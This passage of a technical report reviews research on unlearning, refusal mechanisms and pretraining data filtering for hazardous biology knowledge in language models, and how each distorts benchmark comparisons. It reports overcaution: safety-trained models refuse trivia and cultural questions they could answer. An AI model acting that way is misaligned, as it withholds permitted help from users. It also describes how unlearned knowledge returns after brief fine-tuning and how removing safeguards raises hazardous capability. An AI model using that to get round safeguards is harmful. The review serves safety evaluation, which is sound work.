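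On WMDP, the damage also concentrates on the nearest subject. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied twelve methods to four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU lowered WMDP biology from 69.8% to 32.9% but the rest of MMLU only from 65.7% to 64.7%. In the paper's main comparison, harmless biology fell from 77.5% to 60%, but scores there move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests a sample of about 40 questions. On the full tests, RMU got 107 of 144 college biology questions and 81 of 166 virology questions right, while a method that left the model practically unchanged got 111 and 88. The real loss in harmless biology was therefore about 4 points across the two tests. Computer security fell further, from 82 to 58 correct answers out of 100.

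Multiple-choice tests can miss much of the damage from unlearning, because choosing an answer is easier than writing one. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) tested the unlearned Zephyr model released by Li and colleagues on 105 harmless questions. They wrote the questions around keywords from the unlearned papers and removed any that the papers themselves could answer. Unlearning had barely changed the model's MMLU score, but 45.7% of its answers to the new questions got the lowest possible quality score, usually because they were gibberish or unfinished. None of the original model's answers scored that low. The unlearned model couldn't explain coherently how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine. Ko and colleagues also searched automatically for questions on which the model failed, and 98.7% of its answers to those got the lowest score.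 This isn't a typical failure rate, because the search selected questions the model did badly on.

These methods may not remove even the knowledge they target. Ataee and Triantafillou gave the treated Llama models a small, fixed amount of further training and retested them on WMDP biology, where the original model had scored 69.8%. The RMU model's score rose from 32.9% to 69.4%, and models treated with four other methods ended between 68.7% and 69.8%. Five models that had lost different amounts of knowledge would be unlikely to relearn to about the same level, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights. The only models that did not recover were those that gradient ascent and similar methods had damaged so badly that they guessed on every subject.

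In the same study, RMU had no effect on Qwen3-32B, whose WMDP biology score stayed above 80%. Lee and colleagues, however, used RMU to lower Qwen2.5-14B's score from 79.2% to 22.9%, so Qwen models do not resist unlearning in general. The settings, the model's size or its generation could each explain the difference. *SHRED* (2026) also reports that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge outside the texts that researchers supply for unlearning, which makes both low and high scores after unlearning hard to interpret.

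### Does knowing more make refusals more precise?

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more accurately if it knows what it is refusing to say. They tested this by starting from one Qwen2.5-14B checkpoint and varying the share of correct answers among the marked training examples from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, the models that answered more hazardous questions correctly when given the marker also refused more selectively without it, with a rank correlation of 0.54. In a version of the experiment with longer answers, the correlation was 0.68 across 15 runs.

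This is the opposite of what we would expect from a trade-off between strictness and knowledge, but the experiment tests for one less directly than it seems to. A model trained on wrong answers that follow a marker may learn to answer wrongly after the marker without losing any knowledge. The experiment may therefore have varied only what the models had learned to say, not what they knew. It also used only one base model.

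### What this means for comparisons between commercial models

Based on raw scores on the written virology questions, the refusal-trained copy of Qwen2.5-14B appears to know over a third less virology than the original. Fable's raw GPQA score was misleading in the same way, although its refusals came from a filter rather than from training.

Another problem is that the model families respond differently. Broadly the same recipe left Phi-4-14B with at least 66% of its virology accuracy and Qwen2.5-7B with perhaps as little as 11%, so two developers could do the same safety training and end up with models that look very different. As with the safety tax, the sizes of these losses probably don't carry over to commercial models.

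Unlearning would distort a comparison in another way. After RMU, Qwen2.5-14B refused 0.4% of the hazardous questions, so on a chart of refusal rates against knowledge it would appear among the most permissive and least knowledgeable models. It would look like evidence that permissive models know less, even though its developer would have taken a drastic safety measure.

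## What models still represent when they refuse

Lee and colleagues trained their Qwen model to answer whenever a marker was present, so they could check what it knew about questions it otherwise refused. For other models, which have no such marker, researchers have to infer the missing answer from a different exam format or from the numbers inside the model.

### The same questions with and without options

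In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B all 3,668 WMDP questions, both with the usual four options and without them. Without options, the models had to write their own answers, with ten attempts per question for Llama and eight for Qwen. Llama refused about 10% of these attempts and Qwen about 1%. With options, both models almost never refused.

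The team then grouped the questions by how often each model had refused the written form. Accuracy on the four-option form was about the same in every group, and in several subjects Llama did at least as well on the questions it usually refused as on those it never refused. Qwen got 40 of its 67 refused questions right (60%, or about 46% after correcting for guessing).

This is a rare direct measurement of *u*, the accuracy a model would have reached on the questions it refused. For these two models, *u* was close to their accuracy on the questions they answered, so a refusal-corrected score would have been a fair estimate of what they could recognise. It is less certain what they could have written without answer options. Before any treatment, Lee's Qwen2.5-14B scored 79% on WMDP biology with options and 43% without. Both of Epifantsev's models had also already had safety training, so the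 comparison would miss any knowledge this training had removed evenly across the exam.

### A direction for refusal

A model processes a prompt in successive layers. At each layer, its activations form a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3-8B), which researchers treat as a point in space. To find a refusal direction, they average the points for prompts the model refuses and subtract the average for prompts it answers. For example, in a hypothetical model with two numbers per layer, if refused prompts average (4, 2) and answered prompts average (1, 2), the refusal direction is (3, 0), and only the first number is related to refusal. Adding some of this direction to the activations for a harmless prompt tends to make the model refuse it.

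Andy Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction of this kind controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested that idea on eleven kinds of refusal and related replies, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so there is more than one direction. Yet pushing the model along any of the eleven raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, usually to above 90%, and the choice of direction mainly changed the reason the model gave for refusing. The team found the same in a Llama and a Qwen model.

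The refusal direction also helps explain the exam results. On questions that Llama usually refused, Epifantsev and colleagues measured a similarity to the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 when the model had to write an answer. When the same questions came with answer options, the similarity was under 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The difference was much smaller in Qwen. At least in Llama, a four-option exam barely triggers the refusal mechanism, so it tests knowledge better than it tests safety.

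### "I don't know" and "I won't say"

Models also decline questions because they lack the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these knowledge refusals with safety refusals in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. The prompts in one set might each ask for a phone number. Nobody can supply the number of a character in a made-up novel, and a model should not supply that of a private person in the user's building. The numbers of a national library and the building's management office are fine to give.

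For each kind of refusal, the team subtracted the activations for the harmless prompts from those for the refused ones. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. The share of each direction (measured by squared length) that lies along the line midway between them is

shared part = (1 + cosine similarity) / 2,

or 85% to 90%. The two kinds of refusal separate clearly only in the last layers. There, knowledge refusals favour words about what information is available, and safety refusals favour words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then settles on the grounds.

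The overlap between safety refusals and knowledge refusals is asymmetric. The team trained a simple classifier to distinguish safety refusals from their harmless counterparts using the model's activations. When tested on knowledge refusals, it classified 80% to 86% of prompts correctly, about as well as it did on safety refusals. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, showed the same pattern.

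These findings cover only clear-cut cases. Son and colleagues kept a set of four prompts only if all six models they analysed (the three originals and a retrained version of each) refused the two that should be refused and answered the other two. The analysis therefore leaves out the borderline questions that models wrongly refuse.

### Declining trivia

This shared part could let safety training affect questions a model can answer. If training strengthens a general tendency to refuse, the model may say more often that it doesn't know, even about things it does know. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* documents a different effect, which depends on similar wording. Harmless phrases drew fewer refusals as researchers reworded them to look less like the harmful training examples. The effect described here would not depend on such similarity, since trivia questions don't resemble harmful requests.

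Son and colleagues collected scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, to choose which retrained models to analyse. The table shows those scores before and after safety training alone. The last column is the refusal-corrected score.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B, after | 48.5% | 19.2% | 32.3% | 72% |
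| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 45.3% | 30.3% | 24.5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 39.5% | 20.6% | 40.0% | 66% |
| Gemma-2-9B, before | 68.2% | 19.6% | 12.2% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B, after | 45.5% | 12.6% | 41.9% | 78% |

All three models refused far more trivia questions after the training and answered fewer correctly, but their accuracy on the questions they still answered changed little. Before the training, Gemma failed to answer 31.8% of the questions correctly. Afterwards it refused 41.9%, so at least 10% of the questions must have gone from a correct answer to a refusal. The totals for Llama and Qwen are not enough to show this, though it would be odd if none of their new refusals had replaced correct answers.

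XSTest, a standard check for over-refusal, would have missed the problem. After the same training, all three models refused its harmless but harmful-sounding prompts less often, and Llama's refusal rate fell from 26% to 12%.

Refusals may not fully explain Gemma's decline, because its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU also fell, from 71.2% to 56.7%. Son and colleagues don't report how many of those questions it refused. They also didn't test whether the shared direction caused the extra refusals on trivia, so that link remains a plausible guess.

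The spread can also be avoided, at least in part. When the team trained Gemma on knowledge refusals first and safety refusals second, the model got 67.5% of the trivia right, almost as much as before the refusal training, and its wrong answers fell from 19.6% to 8.8%. In the reverse order, all three models got only 41% to 44% right. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports interference in the other direction, where training a model to be more factual weakened its safety refusals, and likewise attributes it to components that serve both purposes.

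### Survey answers behind refusals

The probabilities a model assigns to words it does not write are another place to look for a withheld answer. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, used them to study culture, not science. They took 864 questions from two large opinion surveys, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the answers of 26 models with those of the people surveyed. Each answer is a number on a scale, and its score is

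1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (top of scale − bottom of scale).

When a model refused, the team looked at the probabilities it had given to the valid answers at the first word of its reply. Suppose a model is 80% likely to begin a refusal and gives the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 2%, 3%, 10% and 5%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these are 10%, 15%, 50% and 25%, so the weighted average answer is 2.9. If the survey average is 3.0, the model's answer scores 0.97.

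The main result concerns 29 questions on subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. The implied answers on refused questions scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave. Zahraei and colleagues call this the alignment veto, meaning that safety training blocks a good answer the model has.

The difference is small, less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The comparison may also favor the refusals, because an average of probabilities can be 2.9, while a model that answers must usually pick a whole number. A fairer test in the paper applies the probability method to both refused and answered cases of the same question.

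| Set of questions | Number | Advantage of refused answers | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 47 | +0.012 | 0.23 |
| Moderately sensitive | 788 | −0.007 | 0.002 |
| Sensitive, chosen by the researchers | 29 | +0.025 | 0.025 |
| Sensitive, chosen by language models | 222 | 0.000 | 0.99 |

The advantage appears in the set of 29 but not in the wider set of 222 that includes them. Zahraei and colleagues infer that the veto applies only to the few topics that safety training targets directly. On another measure, which compares the whole spread of answers and not just the average, the refused cases still have an advantage in the wider set.

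The labels and the probabilities both contain errors. A small language model labelled replies as refusals, and when three people reviewed 500 of its labels, they found that 27% of the supposed refusals contained an answer, often after a long disclaimer. Removing suspect cases from the whole study raised the advantage on the 29 questions to 0.030, so the labelling errors don't explain that advantage. The errors in the probabilities are more worrying. In one model, reversing the order of the answer options changed the score of a typical question by 0.147 and the average score by 0.070, nearly three times the size of the effect. Zahraei and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the figure for any single question.

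The comparison across training stages is more persuasive. Over successive stages of post-training, the open model OLMo-32B went from refusing 9% of the sensitive questions to refusing 19% and then 36%. The accuracy of the answers it still gave rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there. As with the trivia results, the model seems to be withholding knowledge, though the accuracy figures don't cover the questions it had stopped answering.

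Little of this carries over to virology. A model can learn a country's typical attitudes from a great deal of ordinary text, and a vague guess near the middle of a scale will often be close to the average. A specialist fact may appear in only a few papers, and a nearly correct answer gets no credit. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, also studied contested social claims and found that the activations of three small open models often still encoded what the models refused to state, sometimes in much the same form as before they were trained as assistants. Many of those claims have no correct answer, so the result is more about what a model would have said than what it knew.

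Some hidden knowledge is unrelated to refusals. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that the internal activity of three models distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than anything visible in their output, by an average relative margin of 40%. A gap between a model's internal knowledge and its output therefore does not, by itself, measure safety training.

### Small open models and large closed ones

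Researchers can read activations only in models whose weights they have, and most of the models in these studies have 7 to 9 billion weights. For models of that size, there is fairly good evidence that refusing a question is different from lacking the answer. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion weights or more, whose refusals may work differently. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, found that Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models show much greater hazardous capability when their safeguards are removed, and that the increase is larger in larger models. If the trend extends to closed models, safeguards hide the most hazardous capability in the largest ones.

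Closed models also refuse in other ways. Most of Fable's refusals came from an external filter, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe completions. These experiments weren't designed to handle either. Refusals may also spread less to harmless questions in closed models. GPT-5 refused Zahraei's sensitive questions slightly less often than the harmless ones and gave the most accurate answers to them of all 26 models.

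## Removing hazardous text before training

Refusal training and external safeguards leave a model's knowledge of biology mostly intact. Pretraining data filtering, which removes hazardous passages before the model can learn from them, is the one common safety measure intended to reduce a model's knowledge. How much useful knowledge the model loses depends on how much ordinary science the filter removes along with the hazardous text.

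### From word list to discarded documents

The best-documented filter comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The filter was designed to remove text on the subjects covered by WMDP's biology questions. Li and colleagues had released 24,453 papers on those subjects alongside the exam, and about 66,000 papers on general biology, which gave the team labelled examples of what to remove and what to keep.

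The filter starts with a list of specialised terms that a language model extracted from 15,231 of the papers on the target subject. A second pass dropped terms that meant little on their own. The team also dropped terms common throughout biology, keeping a term only if papers on the target subject accounted for at least 40% of its appearances. That left 6,178 terms. A program counts these terms in every document and sends any document with fewer than two straight to the training collection. This check cleared 91.6% of about 410 million web documents using almost no compute.

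The remaining documents go to a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the original examples were scientific papers, so the team had another model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the subject in other forms. The classifier splits a long document into chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk is about the target subject.

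The filter discards a document if the probability that any one of its chunks is hazardous exceeds a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set it at 0.0105, or 1.05%. In a later, science-heavy stage of training, this threshold removed 5% of the documents, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2%.

Leaning towards removal also discards harmless text. In a test on labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of those on the target subject, but 56% of everything it caught was harmless. The share of false alarms is probably higher on the web, where hazardous documents are much rarer. The list flagged 8.42% of the web documents, while the classifier rated only 0.94% as more likely hazardous than not. By the classifier's estimate, the word list alone would discard roughly 31 million documents that are probably harmless, about eight in nine of those it flagged.

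The team replaced the removed text so that every model trained on the same amount. In one version, they used documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text roughly constant. Building and running the filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

### Models that never read the papers

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the training data. The strong filter used only the word list throughout. The weak filter used only the word list on the web documents and added the classifier in the later stage. Guessing would score 25% on all three biology rows below.

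| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
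| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

The filtered models still score well above chance on the full exam, and the usual correction for guessing implies that the strongly filtered one knows a fifth of the answers. Much of that apparent knowledge comes from how the exam is written. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger open model, scored 54.7% when it saw only the options. Three models all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right from the options alone, whereas with random guessing all three would be right on only about 20.

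The second row of the table excludes those 405 questions. The third row uses a stricter format that never presents the four options together. The examiner measures the probability the model assigns to each option as an answer to the question and takes the most probable one. In that format, the filtered models score about the same as guessing, and the unfiltered model scores 11 points higher. A model that is good at multiple-choice tests but has no knowledge of hazardous biology can therefore score far above 25% on the ordinary exam, which is a reason to distrust the lower end of the WMDP scale for any model.

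A filter could also lower scores by removing exam-like documents that help a model learn how to take tests. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the harder WMDP questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

Further training gives more evidence that the knowledge is missing from the filtered models and not just hidden. Models that Ataee and Triantafillou had treated with unlearning regained nearly all of their WMDP biology score after a little extra training, but the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after much longer training on the subject.

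The weak filter hardly changed the general scores. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, which is probably more than chance would produce on an exam that large. The seven-point gain on LAMBADA is harder to interpret, because the unfiltered model scored 47.1% in one set of results and 51.9% in another.

For this report's question, it is important to know whether filtering reduces a model's knowledge of ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues scored high-school and college biology separately, and they describe filtering as having a minor effect on their general tests, which include these subjects. But they left virology and medical genetics out of the biology score because those subjects overlap so much with WMDP. This is reasonable when the aim is to find collateral damage, but it means the score excludes the harmless biology that filtering is most likely to affect.

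The models were also weak. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP biology, while Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size, scores 72%. A model that never learned expert biology can't show how much of it a filter would remove. Because the filter learned to recognize hazardous text from the papers the exam is based on, it may be better at removing the topics WMDP covers than hazardous biology in general.

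The team also tried to replace true knowledge with false by having a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect facts and mixing the results into the training data. But the filtered models' scores often rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-like text, even when wrong, helped the models exploit patterns in the multiple-choice questions.

### One third of a small amount

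Anthropic published its own experiment the same month in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full data and one on filtered data with the same number of examples. The filter targeted text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the exam on hazardous knowledge used questions from WMDP.

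At the chosen threshold, accuracy on that exam fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction, because they measure only the part of the score above chance:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67.

Filtering reduced the model's above-chance score by one third, which matches the published figure. The raw score fell by 2.9 points, or 9%. If the team's margin of 0.4 points for each accuracy is a standard error, the one-third reduction is uncertain by five or six percentage points either way.

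The unfiltered model knew little of this material to begin with. Corrected for guessing, it knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%. The work on guessable questions suggests that a model without the knowledge may score above 25%. If such a model would score 28% through test-taking skill, the same two accuracies would mean that the filter removed about half of the knowledge (2.9 of 5.7 points). By Anthropic's measure, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 46% of the above-chance score on the full exam, and all of it in the format that hides the options.

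At this threshold, scores on general academic questions, computer code and prose did not drop significantly, and neither did scores on the chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. When the team made the filter more aggressive, chemistry and biology scores fell the most. A developer who wanted to remove more than a third would therefore start to remove legitimate scientific knowledge too.

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising harmful text, and their results show how hard it is to judge a filter before training on its output. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless science questions and a helpful-only version answer WMDP questions. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified these documents best, but it was too expensive to run on everything, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that did almost as well. When they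 added Sonnet as a second check on the small model's decisions, the filter failed, and the hazardous score rose slightly. They suspect that real web text differs too much from the generated documents.

### Removing words instead of documents

Removing whole documents can discard useful text. For example, an article about water-saving greenhouses might be dropped because one sentence mentions germs, which would also remove the engineering content. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead.

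Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject and biology as the related subject the models should still learn. A classifier labelled every token in the training text as medical or not. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them, so the model never sees them.

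Rathi and Radford compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents by training models with 521 million parameters at a range of filtering thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of skill at predicting medical text, models trained with tokens removed predicted biology text better than models trained with whole documents removed.

The exam results for models with 1.8 billion weights are less clear-cut. Models trained on either kind of filtered data scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering lowered medical scores more than document filtering did on one of those exams and on MMLU's medical questions, but models trained with the two methods scored equally well on the subjects the filtering was meant to preserve. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and did not affect the other sciences or the humanities. When answering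 common health questions in writing, the token-filtered models were ten to twenty times less correct than the unfiltered one. One of their answers was that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

The effect of both methods grew steadily with model size. Rathi and Radford measure it by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. Their largest model trained with the blank marker did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

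This trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from the few passages that slip through, or from a handful of examples in its prompt, which would make filtering less effective again. They also found that small increases in labelling errors made filters much weaker. A stricter threshold can make up for poor labels in a large enough model, but it reduces the model's performance overall.

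### Refusing what it never learned

Lee and colleagues argued from their Qwen experiments that a model might need some knowledge of a hazardous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest chat models to refuse consumer health questions and answer everything else, then trying them on new questions.

The model trained with medical tokens replaced by the blank marker refused the health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford attribute this to the model only having to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging harm. The model was poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so it could refuse medicine as a whole but would struggle to refuse only part of it. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests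 almost as often as medical ones.

In this experiment, the model that refused more did have less knowledge, because the filter had removed that knowledge before refusal training began. A researcher comparing finished commercial models would see the same pattern and could easily mistake the refusals for the cause.

### Viral proteins

The newest results come from protein language models, which train on sequences of amino acids instead of sentences and learn to fill in hidden parts of a sequence. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained these models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. They removed progressively more viral proteins from the data, starting with only those of viruses that infect humans and ending with all viral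 proteins and their close relatives.

One test measures how well a model's ranking of mutations agrees with laboratory results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the score on viral proteins by 0.124 for the largest model and 0.068 for the next largest, with no significant change for the smaller ones. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the scores rose almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. As in Rathi and Radford's results, the gap widens because unfiltered models keep learning about the subject as they grow and filtered ones mostly don't.

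Filtering did little harm to the models' performance on ordinary protein science. On another test, predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, the largest filtered model even did slightly better on non-viral proteins than the unfiltered one. Removing data on some families of viruses also had little effect on the others, so a narrow filter can be precise but protects only against the families it covers. The effect varied widely between virus families, with one accounting for over three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences may be chance. They also found that anyone with the removed sequences could restore the lost performance with few resources.

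It may be unusually easy to remove hazardous data from a protein model's training set without losing related knowledge, because a database labels each protein with the organism it comes from. Sentences on the web have no such labels marking them as virology or vaccine research.

### gpt-oss: filtered, thinned and still good at biology

The clearest commercial case is OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, from August 2025. The larger of its two versions has 117 billion weights, far more than the experimental models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of its training text using filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half.

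A version that OpenAI trained further in biology scored below o3 on three of four internal biology tests, one point above it on the fourth, and about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether training on less biology data had weakened gpt-oss's knowledge of biology. They compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performs similarly on general science and mathematics but was trained without that reduction. They used versions of both models with their refusals removed, so withheld answers can't explain the result. o4-mini did no better at biology, contrary to their expectation, and gpt-oss scored about as well as its general ability would predict.

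The comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their biology data. That would require a second gpt-oss trained on the full collection, which OpenAI has not published. The comparison also concerns only the thinning. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether o4-mini's data also went through the GPT-4o filters. If it did, both models would share any loss those filters caused.

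It is also not known how much text the filters removed. In its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI complains that developers who mention filtering never describe the method, the amount removed or the measured effect. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective. They suggest that results depend on details of the method that model cards usually leave out.

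Halving a dataset is a weak way to remove a fact. If a fact appears in five documents and the developer drops each document with a probability of one half, the chance that all five disappear is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Only facts that appear in one or two documents have much chance of disappearing, and a model may still learn a fact it sees less often. The halving may therefore have removed very little knowledge, which would also explain why OpenAI found no loss.

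gpt-oss doesn't fit the idea that safer models know less. It was the strictest open-weight model on SecureBio's refusal benchmark, its data had gone through a hazard filter, and on health questions it nearly matched o3 and clearly beat o4-mini. But health questions are far from the filter's target, and the strictest closed models refuse far more dangerous prompts than gpt-oss does.

### Information in the prompt

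Filtering the training text keeps knowledge out of a model's weights, but the model can still use that knowledge if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of papers on the filtered subject and asked each question with and without the summary. The filtered models scored near chance without the summary, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the summary was in the prompt.

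A filtered model connected to a search engine can give users answers that it did not retain from training. It may therefore score higher on an exam than it would from its weights alone, whereas refusals hide knowledge that a model has. Anyone measuring the effect of the filter has to turn search off.

The experiment was easy for the model because the summary always contained the answer and came with no misleading text. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that when hazardous material is that easy to find, a person could read it without the model, so the model adds little. They tested a remedy called circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of hazardous topics. It made the models much worse at using the summaries and complemented the filter.

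The team sees a possible benefit for companies that run models on their own servers. A company could filter the training data and then give only verified scientists access to a database of the removed papers.

### What filtering would cost a stronger model

Anthropic has since decided against relying on filtering to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse at the company, publicly explained that removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do, and that broader filtering gave mixed results. He said that making a model truly unhelpful to an attacker would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools.

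A member of the team behind the 6.9-billion-weight models replied, speaking personally, that Anthropic had not shared enough to settle the matter. Wei had not said how much related knowledge the models lost, how sophisticated the filter was, or whether the tests resembled textbooks or practical work. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run these experiments in full or extrapolated from simpler ones. The team member stressed the importance of what replaces the discarded text. In the 6.9-billion-weight models, replacing the flagged documents with general biology had restored most of the lost harmless knowledge, and knowledge of college-level biology had not dropped notably.

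The published results partly support both positions. Chen and colleagues used a careful filter to remove a third of what little hazardous knowledge their model had, and stricter filtering hurt chemistry and biology first, much as Wei describes. The *Deep Ignorance* models show that filtering can bring scores on hazardous knowledge close to chance while preserving knowledge of textbook biology. Casper and colleagues, who include two leaders of that project, partly agree with Wei. Their review finds that filtering out whole scientific domains gives lasting protection, but filtering out niche topics doesn't.

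The disagreement is about whether hazardous biology can be separated from expert biology at the level where a frontier model is useful to a specialist. No published experiment has tested this. SecureBio's virology exam would be a suitable test because it covers dual-use laboratory methods. A filter that removed those methods perfectly would lower a model's score, and virologists who depend on them would lose the same information as attackers. O'Brien and colleagues regard better classifiers as a solvable engineering problem. Such classifiers would keep many harmless documents that a crude word list removes, but they can't separate the legitimate and harmful uses of a single fact.

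The results on model size don't settle the dispute either. As language models grew to 1.8 billion weights and protein models to 3 billion, filtering reduced performance on the target subject more while sparing related subjects. But gpt-oss is 65 times larger than the largest of those language models, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

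If filtering can't separate expert biology from hazardous text, a developer could still give different users different models. A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team proposed training one model on filtered data for almost everyone, then training a copy further on the removed text for registered scientists. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar approach and found that a developer could add the missing subject back fairly efficiently. From the outside, the pair would resemble Fable and Mythos, but the two models would have different weights, and a gap between their biology scores would measure knowledge that the filtered model lacked.
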